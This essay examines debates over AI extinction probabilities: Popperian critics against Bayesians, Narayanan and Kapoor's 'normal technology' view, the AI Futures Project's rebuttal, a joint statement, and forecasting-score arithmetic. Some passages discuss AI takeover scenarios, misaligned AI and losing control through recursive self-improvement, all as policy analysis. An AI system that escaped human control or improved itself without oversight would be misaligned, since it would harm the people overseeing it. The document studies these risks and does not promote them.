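Deutsch added to Popper's view the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. The claim that the sun rises because a god is happy is easy to vary, since six gods or a sad one would explain the sunrise just as well. The explanation that the Earth is a spinning, tilted sphere is much harder to vary, since a cube would produce different sunrises. Masrani suspects that stories about superintelligence are like the explanation involving the god. If the AI can do whatever the story requires, no observation could count against the story. But he concedes that being hard to vary is a matter of degree, and that the test works better on one's own ideas than on an opponent's.

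Shapira thought this was really Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, which Bayesians express by giving simpler theories a higher starting probability. He tried to separate the two ideas with an example. Someone flips a coin ten times and gets the sequence HHHTHTHHHT, and a friend says the coin always produces exactly that sequence. The friend's theory is very hard to vary, while "the coin is fair" could easily have been "the coin lands heads 60% of the time", yet it would be silly to believe the friend.

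Chugg and Masrani wanted to flip the coin again. When Shapira ruled that out, they said they would reject the friend's theory because a coin can't remember its earlier flips and the friend probably can't control each toss.

Such background knowledge makes a large difference to the result. A fair coin had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that sequence, and the friend's theory made it certain, so the ten flips favour the friend's theory over a fair coin by a factor of 1,024. But suppose someone initially thought there was a one in a million chance that the coin was rigged to repeat some ten-flip sequence, with all 1,024 sequences equally likely. They would have given the friend's theory a probability of about one in a billion, and the flips would raise it to about one in a million, which was the initial probability of any rigging. The friend chose the sequence after seeing it, so the flips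 give no reason to think the coin is rigged.

Shapira put the chance that the coin was an ordinary fair one at about 97% and explained why. Chugg pointed out that he and Masrani had given only reasons, while Shapira had given reasons and then a number. Reasons alone are enough in casual conversation, but they are less helpful when good reasons point both ways and someone has to decide how much to spend.

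### Measured and invented numbers

Chugg said he objects to people comparing invented numbers with measured ones, though he doesn't much mind if they privately think in probabilities. His and Masrani's main example is Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which gives a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI and far smaller chances for volcanoes and asteroids, then combines all the risks into a total of one in six. Geologists can count past eruptions, but nobody has a count of AI catastrophes. Masrani thinks "probability" means two different things here and would like them to have different names.

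In a 2020 letter, *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani makes the point with a joke. Ord starts from experts' view that AI has roughly a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the coming century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too and puts the chance at 0.00001%. A heckler who claims more expertise than either of them shouts that it is a thousand times greater than one half. Masrani concludes that people can defend any number this way and that nobody learns anything from the exchange, because a number that isn't constrained by real or simulated data measures only how confident the speaker feels.

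That is a good objection to citing an expert's number in place of an argument. But it isn't quite true that any number will do. The heckler's is impossible, and the kind of check that exposed the slip in Hickman's example would rule out some others, though a great many would pass.

Shapira's best reply compared nuclear war with asteroid impacts. He couldn't say whether the chance of nuclear war in the next century was 1%, 5% or 90%, but he was confident that it was more than ten times as likely as the impact of a large asteroid. The comparison seems sensible, even though only the asteroid risk has been measured. Chugg didn't say whether he agreed. He asked what ideal Shapira was trying to approximate, and the three of them went on to discuss whether the universe is deterministic. This digression probably hurt the debate more than any other, because a government that has to budget for both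 dangers has to compare them.

Chugg would rather people compare arguments. If Shapira put the risk of nuclear war at one in ten and the political scientist John Mearsheimer put it at one in fifty, each would ask the other why, and they would soon be discussing arsenals and incentives. Chugg thinks a revised number at the end would add nothing. The notes to episode 69 quote Michael Story, who has written about superforecasting. Story says that Dominic Cummings, then a British government adviser, found explanations of what was going on more useful than forecasts during the pandemic. Officials facing a new disease do want to know how it spreads and how to stop it, but they also need a numerical estimate to decide how many hospital beds to prepare.

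### Whether reason requires numbers

Many Bayesians think that a rational person must use probabilities. Their best-known argument concerns a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event and also a 90% chance to its not happening should be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it happens, and 90 cents for another worth $1 if it doesn't. They would spend $1.80 and get back exactly $1. Only people whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability are safe from such losses.

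Masrani answers this in a 2021 post, *The Credence Assumption*. He traces the supposed obligation to a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which derives the rules of probability from three assumptions about belief. The first is that a single real number can express the strength of each belief. Masrani says that no law of nature makes anyone accept this assumption, and that people who don't accept it don't have the obligation.

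Masrani overstates how much depends on Cox's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* treats Cox's theorem, Dutch books and arguments from accuracy as separate ways of defending rules for degrees of belief, so refuting one needn't refute the others. But Masrani's reply also works against the Dutch book argument, as long as he doesn't bet. That argument assumes that, for any bet, a person has a price at which they would take either side, and someone who declines to name one can't lose money this way.

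People without credences still have to make decisions. Masrani's method is to think of several options, criticise each as hard as possible, ask other people to do the same, and choose whichever survives. When a friend was wondering whether to quit a job, Masrani suggested going part-time or taking a leave of absence, which the friend's original choice had left out, rather than comparing the expected value of staying and leaving. Officials could also use this advice, since a table of expected values covers only the policies someone has already thought of.

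In the 2020 letter, Masrani wrote that Alexander and other critics had persuaded him that the risks of unaligned AI called for action. By 2024 he was comparing AI doom to the Rapture, although he still worried about autonomous weapons and face recognition. He seems to have become much less concerned, but without numbers it's hard to tell by how much.

### Betting on an election and on doom

Shapira tried to show that the hosts use probabilities anyway. He asked whether they would bet $10 against his $1,000 on Kamala Harris, or on her opponent if they preferred. Chugg said he would. Such a bet breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 10/1,010, or about 1%. Shapira inferred that Chugg must think the bet has a positive expected value.

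Chugg agreed that he would at some point refuse if Shapira kept lowering the $1,000, and that Shapira could work out a number from that point and call it an expected value. He insisted only that this was a different quantity from the expected value statisticians calculate from data. In effect, he would accept Alexander's word "shmrobability" but wouldn't treat the number exactly like a probability.

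Masrani said that calculating an expected value means multiplying pairs of invented numbers and adding up the results, so people might as well invent the final answer. He then called the election a "knife edge", and Shapira asked how he knew. Masrani answered that polls are data. This is consistent with his view, but it means the election example can't resolve the disagreement about events without data.

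Betting on extinction is hard because nobody could collect. Shapira suggested a loan in which someone would give him $1,000 now and he would pay back double, plus interest, in 20 years. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that the world will have ended by then, so doubling the repayment makes up for the half of cases in which he never repays. If the chance of doom during the loan is *p*, the fair repayment is the usual one multiplied by 1/(1 − *p*). The multiplier is 2 at Shapira's 50%, about 1.03 at 3%, and about 1.004 at 0.38%. Such a loan could show that Shapira means what he says, but it couldn't distinguish a 3% risk from a 0.38% risk, because the ordinary risk of default is larger than the difference.

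### What each side granted about markets

Shapira's strongest evidence was the record of Manifold, a site where people bet on all sorts of questions. By his account, events priced at 70% there happened about 68% of the time. Few of these questions have a neat dataset to draw on, so he took this as proof that probabilities work without one.

Masrani replied that the good record holds only for questions that resolve within about a year. Chugg and Masrani's notes on the debate link to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum as the source. Shapira was delighted, because he saw well-calibrated probabilities for the coming year as nearly all he was defending. Masrani denied conceding anything. He said that anyone can be well calibrated on easy questions, and that he would want to see which questions the site had asked. But he accepted that people can forecast some events within a year, and Chugg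 said in closing that success at betting was the biggest challenge to their view.

Chugg also said that it would come close to refuting him if superforecasters became right 70% of the time, then 80% or 85%. He put their current accuracy at 60% to 65%, because he recalled that their Brier scores are about 0.2, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. His conversion may underestimate their accuracy. A calibrated forecaster who is equally confident on every question and scores 0.2 is right about 72% of the time, which is already above 70%. The figure falls to 60% only if the forecaster is certain about a fifth of the questions and answers 50% on the rest.

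Shapira thought the test unfair because nobody can be right 80% of the time about events that are close to random. He wanted to judge forecasters by calibration alone, but that would be too easy a test, since a forecaster who said "30%" every morning would pass if the event happened on 30% of days. Both sides might have agreed to compare forecasters' Brier scores with those of a simple rule on the same questions.

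Even if Shapira were entirely right about markets, his own p(doom) would have little support. He said that no single Manifold user matches the site's calibration, and that markets can't price doom because nobody would be paid. Chugg asked why anyone should then trust Shapira's estimate. Shapira answered that he reasons in a Bayesian way and that the markets show how well such reasoning works. But a market price combines many traders' beliefs rather than reflecting one person's reasoning. As Chugg had pointed out, it can settle at 50% when half the traders believe 25% and half believe 75%.

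In his 2020 letter, Masrani had gone further and argued that a good record is evidence only about the forecaster, not about the future. Of 37 predictions that Alexander made for 2019 with 80% confidence, 31 came true. Masrani says a pub quiz could have shown equally well that Alexander knows how confident to be. His argument goes too far, since a reliable forecaster's 80% is evidence about an event, just as a reliable barometer's reading is evidence about rain. But the quiz comparison is a good reason for caution about extinction forecasts. Someone who knows how far to trust their memory for history, or their predictions about elections, can still misjudge what they know about AI.

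Another reason Masrani treats technology as a special case is that people can't know the content of a discovery in advance. Halley's comet will return whatever people learn in the meantime, but the arrival of superintelligent AI depends on discoveries that nobody has made. This is a good argument against confident, detailed predictions, but it's less convincing against rough ones, because people can expect progress on a problem without knowing the solution.

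Chugg worried at the end of the conversation that they had "verbosely circled the disagreement". He had earlier given a fair account of why, saying that Bayesians want to know how strongly to believe something given their current evidence, while Popperians want to know how to get better ideas and better evidence. When Shapira asked what to believe before the next coin flip, the hosts kept turning to how to get more evidence.

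### Two separate objections

Narayanan and Kapoor object when a government restricts people because of a credence about extinction. Chugg and Masrani's objection also applies outside politics, so they would tell a private investor not to use the number either. They would probably also be warier of forecasts about AI milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept, since those milestones also depend on future discoveries.

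An argument that satisfied one pair of critics might not satisfy the other. Even if Shapira used bets to convince Chugg and Masrani that his 50% was a good credence, Narayanan and Kapoor could agree and still ask how an official would justify it to a company that has to stop releasing its models. Narayanan and Kapoor would lose their main reason for telling officials to ignore the estimates if a philosopher persuaded them that governments may act on expert judgement without satisfying every reasonable sceptic, but Chugg and Masrani would still say that the experts had made the numbers up. Better evidence could answer both pairs, if researchers ever had data or a tested theory for AI like those they have for asteroids.

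## How Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case, and the answers to it, from late 2024

In late 2024 Kapoor gave interviews about *AI Snake Oil*, the book he and Narayanan had just published. The summary of one, an episode of Tech Policy Podcast also called *AI Snake Oil*, lists among its topics "the incoherence of precise p(doom) predictions", which sounds more like Chugg and Masrani's view than the essay's. In probability theory, beliefs are incoherent if they break the laws of probability, as the figures for Hickman's sceptic did. Narayanan and Kapoor had never accused forecasters of that, and the podcast's producers may have chosen the word. Another listed topic, "p(doom): your guess is as good as anyone's", is much closer to what the two had written.

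Narayanan and Kapoor gave a fuller account of their views in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, will have large effects that take decades to arrive, and that people can stay in control of it. The essay's four parts cover how fast AI will change the economy, how people will keep control of it, what risks it brings, and how governments should make policy when experts disagree this much.

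Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay is probably the paper they had promised in 2024, though they don't say so. It covers the two subjects they had put off, why restrictions would increase the risk and what governments should do instead. They also thank many of the same people, including Seth Lazar and the students on a Princeton course about the limits to prediction. They don't seem to have published any more essays in the 2024 series.

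Narayanan and Kapoor don't answer any critic of the 2024 essay by name, explaining that replying to every counterargument would have made the piece several times longer. But they changed one thing that a reader, Aryeh Englander, had complained about. He had asked whether policies that help even if the risk is negligible should also have to help if it is high. In the 2025 version, a policy should remain helpful, or at least harmless, if its assumptions turn out to be wrong, and this applies equally to people who assume the risk is low.

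### More trouble for cost-benefit sums

Narayanan and Kapoor repeat their 2024 argument against extinction probabilities in one paragraph, then add that even a reliable probability wouldn't be enough to calculate whether a policy is worthwhile. An analyst would also need to know what each policy would do, and they think nobody knows even whether some policies would help or hurt. For example, restricting access to AI might prevent a catastrophe or make one more likely, and they see no reliable way to measure the benefits people would lose. The analyst would also have to quantify the harm of breaking the principle that governments must justify restrictions to the people they restrict, and it's unclear how anyone could do that.

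They offer some evidence that people care about this principle. California's legislature debated an AI safety bill in 2024, and its opponents included scholars as well as companies protecting their interests. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars objected mainly because the state seemed to be exceeding its authority and justifying this with reasons that convinced only people who already shared the bill's unstated premises. This evidence is anecdotal, and it shows that a lack of justification causes political trouble, not that the opponents were right.

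The point about consequences is a good one, but it also weakens their own advice. Saying that a policy will help in many possible futures requires predicting what it will do in each of them. If the effects of restrictions are too uncertain to include in a calculation, the effects of the alternatives may be too.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which they take from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens. A resilient society can suffer a shock, limit the damage and keep working. Marchant and Stevens contrast this with analysing risks in advance, taking precautions against them, and making people pay for harm afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that advance analysis and precaution suit AI badly, because the risks are so hard to identify before people start using a system.

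They sort the policies into four groups:

- protecting things that help a society cope with any shock, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, for example through research on risks, technical expertise in government and rules that make developers disclose more
- direct defences that would help whatever happens with AI, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
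- spreading AI and control over it more widely, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They also want governments to treat better evidence as a goal in itself and to judge any AI policy partly by how much people would learn from it. An official might favour open models because outside researchers can study them, or closed models because their developers can more easily watch how people use them.

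A society can't recover from extinction, which limits resilience as an answer to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of resilience partly deals with this, because it includes making harm less likely after a shock, such as a sudden jump in what attackers can do. They think better computer security and stronger protection for critical infrastructure would help against misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developer's or user's intentions), as they do against human attackers. That seems plausible for systems not much more capable than people. Against an AI that could defeat every such defence, only the preventive part of resilience would be useful, and the two sides disagree about whether such an AI is possible.

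### Policies that help in one future and hurt in another

The fourth group is a good test of whether officials can do without probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they still recommend that governments pursue them cautiously and prepare to change course. Someone who expected an uncontrollable superintelligence would recommend the opposite, so the advice seems to depend on thinking such an AI unlikely.

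A small calculation shows how unlikely it may have to be. Suppose that promoting open models does one unit of good if AI stays normal, and *h* units of harm if it becomes hard to control. Let *q* be the chance that it becomes hard to control. On average, the policy does more good than harm only if

*q* < 1/(1 + *h*)

*q* has to be below about 1% if the harm is a hundred times as large as the benefit, and below about 0.01% if it is ten thousand times as large. Narayanan and Kapoor would refuse to do this calculation because nobody knows *q* or *h*. But officials have to decide whether to promote open models, and if they do promote them, they are acting as though *q* were small enough.

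One possible defence is Narayanan and Kapoor's burden-of-proof rule, which lets a government allow open models without estimating anything. This works against a ban, but it doesn't justify spending public money to promote open models or setting up several competing regulators, because both go beyond leaving people free to act.

A stronger defence would be that restrictions fail even if superintelligence is coming, because then the weights wouldn't matter. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument against "nonproliferation", their term for limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. They say the knowledge needed to build such systems is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to keep control. If many products depended on a few models, one flaw would affect them all. Fewer researchers would have the access they need to study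 safety. And developers who want to control AI centrally may give it more autonomy and access to data, which would increase the danger they fear.

Readers had been waiting for this argument since 2024, and parts of it are convincing. But in the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, and that policymakers therefore face a dilemma. If it might help, restrictions are better in some futures and worse in others, and officials must again judge which futures deserve more weight.

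Being ready to change course would also help, but less with open models than with most policies, because a government can't recall a model people have already downloaded, even if it stops new releases. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this when they explain why supporters of nonproliferation want to prohibit open releases.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a rough weight of their own by describing their picture of the future as the median outcome, although they haven't tried to quantify probabilities. A median is little help in choosing policy, because someone could think a normal future is the most typical one and still give a disastrous one a 1% or a 30% chance. Those two estimates could call for very different policies on open models.

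The objection has much less force against the "no regret" policies. An official doesn't need to know the risk of extinction to see that whistleblowers should have legal protection. Probabilities matter again when the official has to decide how much to spend, and on what. Narayanan and Kapoor want more money for research on questions that matter if AI is a normal technology, such as how criminals actually use it, because they think current safety research concentrates too much on dangerous capabilities. Their critics at the AI Futures Project reply that papers on bias, fairness and similar concerns already outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the main AI conferences. Both sides support research on risks but would divide the money differently because they disagree about which risks are serious.

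### The AI Futures Project's reply

Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become superintelligent. Later that year, in the project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he and his colleagues answered Narayanan and Kapoor's restated version of their 2024 argument.

Most of the reply is about how fast AI will advance. The part on probability concerns a distinction that Narayanan and Kapoor had introduced between speculative risks and others. They call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk by this definition. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war isn't a speculative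 risk. An analyst might put its chance in the next decade at 10%, but the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet, and more observations probably won't settle it. Catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk by the same definition.

The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would give either 0% or 100% for nuclear war too. Forecasters without it have to start from a rough frequency, such as one nuclear conflict in 80 years, and then argue about how to adjust it. Their estimates vary widely. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project accepts that an AI catastrophe is harder to forecast, but sees this as a difference of degree.

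Both sides agree that AI differs from other events in degree, as Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2024, but the size of the difference matters. The middle half of those nuclear forecasts spanned a factor of 2.5, while the middle half of the AI experts' extinction forecasts in the 2022 tournament spanned a factor of nearly 50. The samples and questions aren't strictly comparable, but an official could reasonably use the first range and distrust the second.

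The AI Futures Project also takes Narayanan and Kapoor to be suggesting that policymakers should give less attention to speculative risks, though it admits they never say so outright. That reading isn't quite fair, because Narayanan and Kapoor do ask for more research and monitoring. Astronomers took the risk from the asteroid YR4 seriously and kept measuring, and their 2% estimate of an impact was well founded. If misalignment is speculative in the same sense, the natural response is to investigate it urgently. But astronomers knew they had years to take more measurements, and nobody knows how long there is to find out whether AI will be controllable.

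Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project use Covid-19 to argue that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as though they were certain of safety. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the virus. "Growthers", who turned out to be right, extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" saw the same figures but thought the worst outcomes were unlikely because the world doesn't usually change that fast.

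That lesson is correct, and it is the best reply to anyone who concludes that nothing needs doing because the probability is unreliable. Covid-19 is a weaker argument for using p(doom), because the growthers had daily case counts, a simple model of exponential growth and a history of earlier pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor say extinction estimates lack that kind of support. The AI Futures Project also anticipates the complaint that it picked a fear that came true over one that didn't, such as the 1910 panic about Halley's Comet. It answers that it only wants people to use the best tools they have, including expert judgement, common sense and weighing risks against benefits.

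The AI Futures Project's sharpest criticism is that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standard selectively. They worry that AI will erode social trust and entrench discrimination, but nobody has a precise model of either risk, and the group doesn't think anyone should need one before worrying. It also asks whether measures against discrimination would meet Narayanan and Kapoor's test of legitimacy. A law against biased hiring software, for example, limits what companies may do, and some reasonable people would oppose it.

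Narayanan and Kapoor can partly answer this criticism. They point to the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for the social harms they fear, and researchers can measure bias in software that companies already use. Neither point covers social trust, because it's far from clear whether AI will increase or reduce it. The criticism shows that officials regularly act on worries that nobody can quantify, and that a strict rule against restrictions based on disputed beliefs would rule out some laws that Narayanan and Kapoor probably support. It doesn't make extinction estimates any more reliable.

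The AI Futures Project denies wanting to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone. It expects company models to become dangerous long before open ones do, and says that most real proposals would regulate companies or set up treaties between countries. If so, the clash over open models is smaller than the 2025 essay suggests. Alexander and his colleagues consider Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", since they want many of the same policies. But where policies conflict, they repeat the objection about weights, insisting that officials must take account of the distinct possibility that AI is the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.

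Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer point by point. In September 2025 they renamed their newsletter after the new essay and wrote, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), that Alexander's response "mostly talks past us". They then discussed disagreements about AI improving itself, how fast people adopt AI, and the limits of human ability. They didn't reply to the criticism of speculative risk or to the charge of a double standard.

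Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they won't describe the world of 2035 or 2045, as Daniel Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors keep asking them to. They think writing such scenarios makes sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They say institutions will have to react quickly to effects that nobody foresaw "instead of relying on the false comfort of prediction". They cite a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo predicted the technology of the following years very accurately but was mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has conceded.

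In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also write that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale rather than slightly. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. A government that follows their advice on open models therefore risks a large mistake, and would want to know how likely that is.

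### What the joint statement has each side accept

In November 2025 Asterisk published a joint statement by the two sides, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor signed it with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Alexander didn't sign. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. Several of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

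Much of the agreement concerns "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. The table lists all eleven points. Where the last column is empty, they record no disagreement.

| Both sides accept that | They still disagree about |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Whether it might stop being normal slightly earlier |
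| Strong AGI built and used within a decade would not be normal | Whether developers could create it in a laboratory, without slow learning from the real world |
| AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much those scores show about real work |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI probably won't arrive before then | How long such failures will last, and when strong AGI might come |
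| AI will be at least as important as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power | Whether other controls would be enough for much more capable AI |
| Today's AI must not control critical systems by itself | Whether it might do so later, after rigorous proof of safety |
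| Developers should be open about safety, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers and researchers | |
| Governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing | |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | |
| A secret, rapid increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one | Whether AI that improves itself would advance that fast |

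The signatories don't give a probability of extinction. That is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 advice, because people with very different expectations agreed on audits, transparency and government expertise without settling who was right. They describe such actions as sensible in any possible future.

They managed this partly by taking no position on open models, licensing, export controls or a pause in development, where one side considers dangerous what the other considers a safety measure. They also write that it's important to find out as soon as possible which of the two futures is coming, and that they are working together on ways to measure it. Finding out would matter much less if every important policy made sense in both futures.

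The statement also illustrates Hickman's point about words. In the heading of the point on benchmarks, the signatories say that AI will "likely" match experts soon, but in the explanation they say only that this is "possible" by 2027 or 2028. Someone who gave it a 10% chance could sign the second version but not the first. By contrast, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, and a footnote lists their dates from April as 2028, 2031 and 2031. Readers can see how much each of them changed his mind in seven months, which they couldn't do if all three had written "fairly soon".

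### Restrictions reconsidered in 2026

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI's effect on jobs but not of its dangers. He thought AI's unpredictable abilities justified extraordinary rules, including some to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which is mostly about people misusing AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

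Narayanan and Kapoor judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification they require. This test is more flexible than the principle of legitimacy they used in 2024. They now say that precaution is sometimes warranted, and that reasonable people can disagree about export controls on chips, which they had listed among the nonproliferation policies in 2025.

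A sliding standard is easier to defend, but it still requires officials to estimate likelihood. If a precautionary rule needs a stronger justification than an ordinary rule, officials have to judge how strong the case for it is, and that must depend partly on how likely the harm is. They may be able to use rough categories instead of percentages.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Defenders used the same tools to fix the flaws, so governments never had to restrict the tools. The transition was rough, and at one point teenagers could take down leading shopping sites. People could repair those failures and learn from them, so the history is reassuring about most cyberattacks but much less so about a catastrophe that leaves no second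 attempt.

They also concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They doubt that it would help for more than a few months, since open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and they want governments to concentrate on strengthening defences. Yet they describe the US government's record on this as underwhelming. It had taken no concrete action even on the audits and transparency rules that both sides support. Their alternative to estimating the risk therefore depends on work that, by their own account, governments do badly.

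Narayanan's view of self-improving AI has moved further. In July 2026 he told a machine-learning conference that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that people should take this possibility seriously, though he isn't very worried about it. He still expects recursive self-improvement to run into limits outside the laboratory.

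In a note that September, Narayanan wrote that people can stay in control of AI as long as they are involved at enough points in building it. Fully automated self-improvement could end that control. He wrote that it is arguably a better target for regulation than how much computing power a developer uses or the harm a model might do. He also welcomed a statement by OpenAI that nobody should attempt it until it is safe.

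Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor appears to have withdrawn the 2024 claim about extinction probabilities, but this changes what they might allow a government to do. A rule against fully automated AI research would restrict AI development before anyone had shown that it caused harm, and in 2024 they told governments to reject restrictions on development. The rule has a better claim to legitimacy than most, because it would restrict the companies creating the danger. Narayanan also reached it without using a p(doom), by thinking about how people might lose control. A company that wanted to go ahead could still ask how likely that loss of control is, and he would have to answer with a judgement that some reasonable people reject.

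## Whether a forecasting record can vouch for an extinction estimate

People often trust a judgement they can't check because the person making it has usually been right before. An official might accept a forecaster's estimate of a 1% chance of extinction from AI for that reason, without asking how the forecaster arrived at it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecasting record could justify this. They say that extinction is too unlike the events forecasters have practised on, and that a record contains almost no information about how well someone handles very small probabilities. They support the second reason with a calculation.

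### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor consider two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F and G answer different sets of questions, but in both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so an event with a one in a million chance gets 1% from G. F is the better forecaster, but it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of the better average score.

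To see where these numbers come from, start with a question whose true probability *p* is below ε. By saying ε, G adds the following to the expected penalty:

- Brier score: (ε − *p*)²
- Logarithmic score: *p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε))

G does as well as F on all other questions, so the average gap over all questions is the integral of each expression from 0 to ε. For the Brier score, that is ε³/3. For the logarithmic score, it is about ε²/4, because the first term contributes −ε²/4 and the second about ε²/2. With ε at 0.01, the gaps are about 0.00000033 and 0.000025.

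Luck easily hides gaps that small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over *N* forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*). F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the gap is 1.645 times that, which gives

*N* = 1.645² × 0.1 / gap²

This comes to about 430 million forecasts for the logarithmic score and 2.4 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor got round numbers because they kept only the powers of ε, 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, and used a round number for the variance. Their arithmetic is fine, given their assumptions. With the exact variances (0.25 and 0.04), and counting G's luck as well as F's, the answers are about two billion and just under two trillion.

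### Giving both forecasters the same questions

The most important assumption is that F and G answer different questions. Nearly all the luck in their scores comes from events that could easily go either way, such as one with a 40% chance. In a tournament, forecasters mostly answer the same questions, so F and G would both say 40% and get the same score on that event whatever happened. An evaluator who compares them question by question can ignore that luck.

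The figures in the rest of this subsection are new calculations, not taken from the essay. With shared questions, the average gap in the logarithmic score is still ε²/4, but the variance of the difference falls from 0.1 to about ε²/4. *N* is then 1.645² × 4/ε², or about 108,000. For the Brier score, the variance is about ε⁴/3 and *N* is about 81,000.

Even then, 99% of the questions do not help distinguish F from G, because they disagree only about events with a true probability below 1%. An evaluator who asked only about such events would need about a thousand questions.

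| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G, all probabilities | 430 million | 2.4 trillion |
| Same for both, all probabilities | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same for both, rare events only | 1,080 | 810 |

(These figures treat the total difference in scores as following a bell curve. That is a little rough when only about five of the thousand rare events happen, and a more exact method raises the logarithmic figures in the last two rows by roughly a quarter.)

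G's error is also quite mild. The true probabilities below the floor average 0.5%, so G's forecasts there are typically about double the true probability. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about people who say 1% when the truth is one in a million, a much larger error that is easier to detect. If 1% were right for each of 299 independent events, the chance that none of them happened would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Someone who gives 1% to one-in-a-million events will therefore almost certainly fail a test at the standard 5% level after about 300 such questions.

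Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an overall average can hide this fault. But they exaggerate when they call it "simply empirically undetectable", because an evaluator can look at the rare questions separately.

Smaller estimates are harder to test. Rejecting a probability of *p* takes about 3/*p* misses in a row, where a miss is a forecast event that doesn't happen. An evaluator would need 99 misses to reject 3%, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100, and 787 to reject the superforecasters' 0.38%. Rejecting one in a million would take about three million. A run of 300 misses could show that a forecaster's 1% is too high, but not whether another forecaster should have said one in a thousand or one in a million.

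Those misses would also have to come from questions about other subjects, such as rare floods, coups or bank failures. The test would be worth running, because it would identify people who are unwilling to give any event a probability below 1%. It wouldn't show whether someone who is good at forecasting floods understands AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about dissimilar events therefore still holds, and their argument about forecasting records depends more on that point than on the hundred million forecasts.

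Short records can also favour people who dismiss rare dangers. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe, such as a pandemic, each year. On average, 50 years pass before one happens, and until then the people who say 2% have a worse record than those who say roughly 0%. Any given decade has an 82% chance of passing without a catastrophe, so an official who picked advisers by their last ten years of scores would probably pick those who said roughly 0%.

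### Whether scoring rewards high estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules push estimates up. Logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens, but only a very small one to a forecast of 1% if it doesn't. They conclude that a forecaster who has only a range in mind should choose its higher end.

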